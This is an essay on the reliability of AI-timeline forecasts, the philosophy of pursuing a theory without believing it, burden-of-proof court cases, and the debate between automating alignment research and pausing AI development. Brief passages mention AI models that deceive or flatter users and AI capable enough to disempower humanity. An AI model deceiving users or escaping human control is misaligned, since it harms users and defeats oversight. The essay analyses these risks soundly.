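*AI 2027* based its 2025 model on a measurement of what AI can already do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of four and a half months. It assigned a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

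Titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what this curve implies. The total time for all future doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, because that value doesn't appear in the formula. When somebody changed the initial horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

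Titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3–30%. For a second version of the model, the team described fitting a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but their simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that the team shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model.

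The objection most relevant to "least bad" concerns the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with plausible arguments about which data to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

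Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct the graph. They kept the superexponential curve, arguing that once an AI system can do very long tasks, doubling their length requires few new skills. They also argued that forecasters should include important factors even without data on them, and should adjust a fitted curve by judgement. Lifland still considered their model the "least bad" available, and thought it worth publishing so that others could see its assumptions and improve on it. His updated version gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but nearly all of the team still saw the scenario's year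 as one of the most likely, which is different from thinking the event more likely than not by then.

### Is a bad model better than none?

Lifland asked which model titotal would use instead. One candidate was METR's own trend, with a constant doubling time. It puts a superhuman coder in 2031 if that requires a horizon of six weeks, as one of the forecasters thought, or in 2035 if it requires ten years, as Lifland thought. Titotal didn't endorse this or any other curve, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that such plans still require some idea of how likely the various outcomes are. That is fair, but a rough idea doesn't have to come from one detailed model. One commenter suggested using many different models, including some in which progress slows, and giving *AI 2027* very little weight.

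Another commenter argued that a bad formal model can be worse than no formal model, and gave two examples from economics. Several editions of Paul Samuelson's famous textbook suggested that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one within a few decades. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies had on average shrunk slightly when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, and politicians across Europe used this to argue for spending cuts. Three years later, other economists found a spreadsheet error and some questionable choices in the calculation, and put the average at 2.2% growth instead.

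A model can do harm, though the examples don't show that people would have judged better without the models. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The 90% forecast is better on average only if the event's real chance is above 70%. If the real chance is lower than that, a model that moves people from vague ignorance to a confident 90% makes them worse off, even if every other published model is worse, because they could have said 50%.

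In an essay replying to titotal, another writer accepts most of the technical criticism but argues that flawed models are still useful. Like Lifland in his law school example, the writer points out that ignoring a forecast is also a bet. The writer adds that most people do too little about AI, and that those who influence policy can't wait for evidence as rigorous as a physicist would like, because it may arrive too late. This is a sensible case for taking early dates seriously when making plans, but it gives no reason to think the *AI 2027* curve is accurate. Someone could use the same case to defend acting on any model with early dates.

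One commenter suggested using the model only to check that the forecasters' general view of AI did not contradict known trends. This could have worked if the data had ruled out many views, but titotal's six curves suggest that a forecaster with enough freedom in choosing a curve can make almost any view pass the check.

### The team's later models

The forecasters' revisions show how much a best available model can change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. Much of the change came from their expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation. The predicted date is still very sensitive to how superexponential the growth is.

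Three months later they moved the other way, to earlier dates. They now forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason they gave was a switch to a new version of METR's measurements. In the middle of the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. The team had better evidence by then and felt "somewhat more confident".

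They deserve credit for revising the forecast in both directions and explaining why. But in 2025 their best model's forecast for the same question changed by three to five years within months. Anyone who had used the earlier version to justify a range of, say, two years on either side of its median would have been far too confident. The size of such revisions is a useful minimum for a forecast's uncertainty. The uncertainty should be larger still if successive models from one team share many assumptions, as they do here and as Cotra's six anchors did in all relying on the same rate of algorithmic progress.

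### From a ranking to a probability

Even if Lifland is right that his team's model is the least bad, that only ranks it above the others. To get a probability from a ranking, one also has to decide how likely the top model is to be roughly right, and what to believe if it isn't.

Suppose the best model gives an 80% chance that AI will fully automate coding by 2030, and its only serious rival gives 30%. You think the best model is twice as likely to be right as its rival, but you also think there is a good chance that both are badly wrong. You might give them 40% and 20%, and leave 40% for the catch-all. If you would put the chance at 40% when neither model is right, your overall probability is

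0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54

So you can agree that the first model is the best and still be much less confident than that model alone would make you. The last 0.4 in the sum is also little more than a guess. If it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7, your overall probability could be anything from 42% to 66%. A third model that made the first look even better by comparison would not narrow this range unless it also gave you reason to think the first was accurate.

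Sometimes plausible estimates vary so widely that even the best one isn't worth giving. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* recalled having to estimate, in 2015, how large the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied more than a thousandfold. The commenter explained this at the start of the report and gave no estimate. The rest was mostly a flowchart of how the market might develop and what the company should do in each case.

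## What should one do when only one method is available?

The carbon-fibre report could leave out the estimate and still be useful. Researchers who know only one method have to decide whether to work on it, and they can make that decision without believing the method is correct. Many nineteenth-century chemists treated the atomic theory of matter this way. One of them, Edward Frankland, quoted in *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990), could not "accept it as true" but planned to go on using it "as a useful ladder".

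### Working on a theory without believing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between scientists asking whether the evidence for a theory is good enough to accept it as true and asking whether the theory is worth working on further. He thought a new theory can be worth pursuing because it is solving problems quickly, even if an older one has solved more in total.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare pursuing an idea to making an investment, where one weighs what one might learn against the time and money required. One can ask whether an idea is a better investment than another, or whether it is worth any investment at all. With a single option, only the second question arises, and the lack of a rival doesn't help to answer it. Whitt recounts that in the 1880s the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff compared the kinetic theory, which explains heat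 by the motion of molecules, to an investment that barely paid the going interest rate of 4%, and judged it not worth pursuing. The theory turned out to be right, so he was too pessimistic, but it was sensible to ask whether it was worth pursuing.

An idea can also be worth pursuing even if it turns out to be wrong. Duerr and Fischer mention the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs particle. They add that judging an idea worth pursuing is not a form of the indirect confirmation that Dawid describes. That seems right, because one good reason to pursue an idea is that testing it takes few resources, which doesn't make it more likely to be true.

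Van Fraassen made a different distinction, between accepting a theory and believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a scientist who accepts a theory in his sense believes that all its claims about observable things are true, and commits to dealing with new phenomena in its terms. The scientist can still be agnostic about unobservable things, such as electrons.

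Accepting a theory in van Fraassen's sense requires much more than pursuing it. It means believing that the theory is right about all observable events, including future ones, which is close to what Dawid and colleagues mean by calling a theory correct. A physicist who gives string theory a 20% chance of fitting all future observations can pursue it but can't honestly accept it. The distinction between acceptance and belief is also less useful for methods than for theories, because people can usually observe whether a method works. An engineer who accepts that a bridge design will hold already believes everything about the design that matters to people crossing the bridge.

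### How much to spend on looking for something else

Suppose a laboratory knows one method for solving a problem. If it spends its whole budget on this default, it has a 40% chance of success. If it spends a tenth of the budget on looking for alternatives, the default's chance falls to 38%. But with probability q, the search finds an alternative that works half the time, independently of whether the default works. The laboratory then succeeds with probability

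0.38 + 0.62 × q × 0.5 = 0.38 + 0.31q

This is more than 0.40 if q is above 0.02/0.31, or about 6.5%. If q is 20%, the chance of success rises to 44%. Nobody can know q precisely, for the same reasons nobody can say how likely an unconceived alternative is, but the laboratory only needs to judge whether q is above 6.5%.

The answer depends heavily on how good the default is. The table is based on the assumption that the search always reduces the default's chance of success by a twentieth of its value.

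| Chance of success with the whole budget | Default's chance with nine tenths of it | Search pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 38% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 62% |

People who overrate a default because it has no rival will also spend too little on looking for one. The threshold for q also depends on the assumption that the two methods fail independently. If the alternative tends to fail for the same reasons as the default, and works only 20% of the time when the default has failed, q has to be above 16%.

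A search that can't finish before the deadline loses two percentage points and gains nothing, so the laboratory should spend everything on the default. If the search has a one in four chance of finishing in time, q has to be above 26% for the search to be worthwhile. But people often choose their own deadlines. If q is 20%, the laboratory should be willing to postpone the deadline as long as it loses less from the delay than the four points it stands to gain.

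All these calculations assume that the laboratory goes ahead. If failure does as much harm as success does good, even a 44% chance of success makes going ahead worse than doing nothing. In general, if success does an amount of good G and failure does an amount of harm L, going ahead is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above L / (G + L). This threshold is 90% when failure is nine times as bad as success is good, and having no alternative method doesn't lower it.

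### The ship and the submarine

An English court case shows how easily people overlook the option of not choosing. In August 1978 the *Popi M*, an old cargo ship, was off Algeria in calm seas when water burst into the engine room through a hole in the hull. The crew escaped, and the ship sank in deep water. The owners claimed on their insurance. The House of Lords explained in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985) that the owners had to prove that a "peril of the sea" had probably caused the loss, while the insurers did not have to prove anything.

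The owners suggested that a submarine had hit the ship. The insurers suggested that the hull had worn out, and the trial judge, Thomas Bingham, rejected their detailed account of how. That left the submarine or some kind of wear and tear that nobody could explain. Bingham had listened to the submarine theory with disbelief throughout the trial, but he accepted it on the balance of probabilities. He preferred a named explanation to an unspecified one, much as people do when they look at an incomplete fault tree.

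The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overruled him. Lord Brandon gave the reasons, which the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013). Bingham could have taken a "third alternative" and found that the owners had not proved their case. Sherlock Holmes's rule, that whatever remains after you have eliminated the impossible must be the truth, works only if you know enough to eliminate everything else. Bingham did not, because no diver could reach the hole. It also makes no sense to call an event both extremely improbable and more likely than not. If there were a 10% chance that a submarine was the cause and a 2% chance that the insurers' account was right, the submarine would be five times as likely as the insurers' account but still probably not the cause.

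*Nulty* concerned a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge had narrowed the causes to an electrician's cigarette and a faulty cable. He held that because the cable was so much less likely, the cigarette became the probable cause "in law". The Court of Appeal held that no such rule exists. After ruling out other causes, a judge must still ask whether the remaining one is more likely than not. The court still blamed the cigarette, because the electrician had been alone in the building, nothing about the explanation was physically odd, and other evidence pointed to him. Elimination can therefore be enough when the remaining option is plausible in its own right and the list of alternatives is nearly complete.

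A judge can decline to choose because the law already determines the outcome. The side with the burden of proof loses, which is why the owners of the *Popi M* got nothing. Outside a courtroom, people often disagree about who has that burden, and so about what counts as doing nothing.

### Should AI do the alignment research?

In 2023 a team at OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a person at working out how to align other AI systems. The team later broke up, but the leading companies still expect to need such a system, because people may not be able to keep up with AI that improves itself. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) says this "may be the only solution on the table". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the magazine that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options".

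Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, has a better argument than the lack of options. He says that people can take on the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The model would then work on the harder problem of aligning a superhuman system.

There is some evidence that AI can do part of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or flattering them. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents could measure their progress on safety benchmarks, and much alignment research has no such score. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public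 test of whether a model is trustworthy enough to do this research by itself. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who thinks automated alignment research will be crucial, points out that AI capable enough to help much would also be capable enough to disempower humanity, so people would need to have aligned it fairly well already.

Greenblatt's remark begins with "if progress speeds up", and people who want to halt or delay AI development dispute that it has to. Delay doesn't align anything, so it isn't an alternative if the goal is to align a superhuman system as soon as somebody can build one. It is an obvious alternative if the goal is to avoid a catastrophe, but people who call automated research the only plan have usually dismissed it as politically impossible.

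That judgement looked sounder in May 2026, when Transformer reported that no company seemed willing to slow down unless the others did. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. A favourable response doesn't commit a company to slowing down, but these responses make it harder to say that nobody would consider it.

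The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that the company that stops will fall behind. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, gives the best answer so far. Irving proposes that a leading company stop research on making its models more capable, on terms that suit its own organisation, and move the staff to alignment and products. If the other companies didn't follow, it would start training again. This limits what the company can lose and tests whether the others would follow, which nobody can find out by arguing. Irving has also helped to map out how AI could take over alignment research, so he evidently doesn't see pausing and automating alignment research as rival plans.

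Other people think a pause would be very hard to undo. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on heavy investment, which would disappear during a pause and might not return. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had already argued that people are unlikely to forget about a technology that good, and compared the worry to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are in because you might never get warm again. Grace seems right that a pause is unlikely to become permanent, though investors could well take years to come back. This objection applies less to a limited pause like Irving's, because the company would keep selling and improving products.

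The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) argues that developers should have clear evidence of safety before they build AI that rapidly improves itself, and should make specialised models in the meantime. wolajacy thinks the people who want to stop development have to justify stopping it. No court has assigned the burden, and in practice development continues until somebody decides to stop it.

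One can support both plans. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safe development depends on restraint, progress in safety research, and the ability to judge risks. In the budget example, a pause moves the deadline. That helps little if nobody uses the extra time, and automated research is one way to use it. So the arguments for automating alignment research are good reasons to pursue it, but much weaker reasons to build superhuman AI on the assumption that the research will succeed.

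Companies do sometimes decline to go ahead. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model was therefore possible, but OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it had much less to lose by waiting than a leading company would now. It was also a far smaller step than a pause, because OpenAI kept developing new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that how likely people are to lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or legally required, to withhold it if it shows warning signs.

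### How a default stays unrivalled

Relying on a default can prevent people from finding alternatives, as Oriti complains about physics, because money and students go to the method with the best results and then produce more of them. Suppose two methods are equally good, each producing results in proportion to its funding, but one starts with 60% of the money. If funders divide each round in proportion to results, the split stays the same. If they favour the leader more strongly, dividing the money in proportion to the square of each method's results, the leader gets 69% in the next round, then 84%, then 96%. Someone who arrived at that point would see one successful method and what looks like a failed search for others.

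Transformer gives an example from medicine. In 2006 a paper reported that a particular form of the protein amyloid beta impaired memory in rats, which strengthened the theory that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease. Scientists cited it thousands of times, but some of its images had been manipulated, and the journal retracted it in 2024. The magazine suggests that the theory may have led the field in the wrong direction for nearly 20 years. That overstates the paper's influence, since amyloid was already the leading theory in the 1990s. The theory may also be partly right, because a drug that removes amyloid slowed patients' decline by about a quarter in a large trial reported in 2022. But the other explanations have had much less funding, so it is hard to tell how good they are.

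In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin reported more systematic evidence that leading scientists keep rivals out, even without meaning to. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Presumably they could have done some of this work sooner.

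One remedy is to fund people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, supports selected biologists for years at a time, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, mostly pays for specific projects that a panel has approved. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the institute's scientists with similar scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimated that the programme led its scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were trying riskier ideas.

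These results are encouraging, but the institute chose its scientists for their promise and also funded them generously, so the freedom to change direction may not explain the whole difference. A highly cited paper also doesn't necessarily contain an alternative method. To test whether funding leads to alternatives, a funder could pick a field with one dominant method, randomly select qualified applicants to receive money on condition that they work on something else, and count how many find a method that works.

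AI could make such searches much cheaper. If the laboratory in the budget example could search with a hundredth of its budget, and lost only 0.2 percentage points on the default, searching would be worthwhile whenever q was above 0.7%. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment were improving the default, by looking for better ways to train existing kinds of models. Somebody would have to direct them to search for alternatives.
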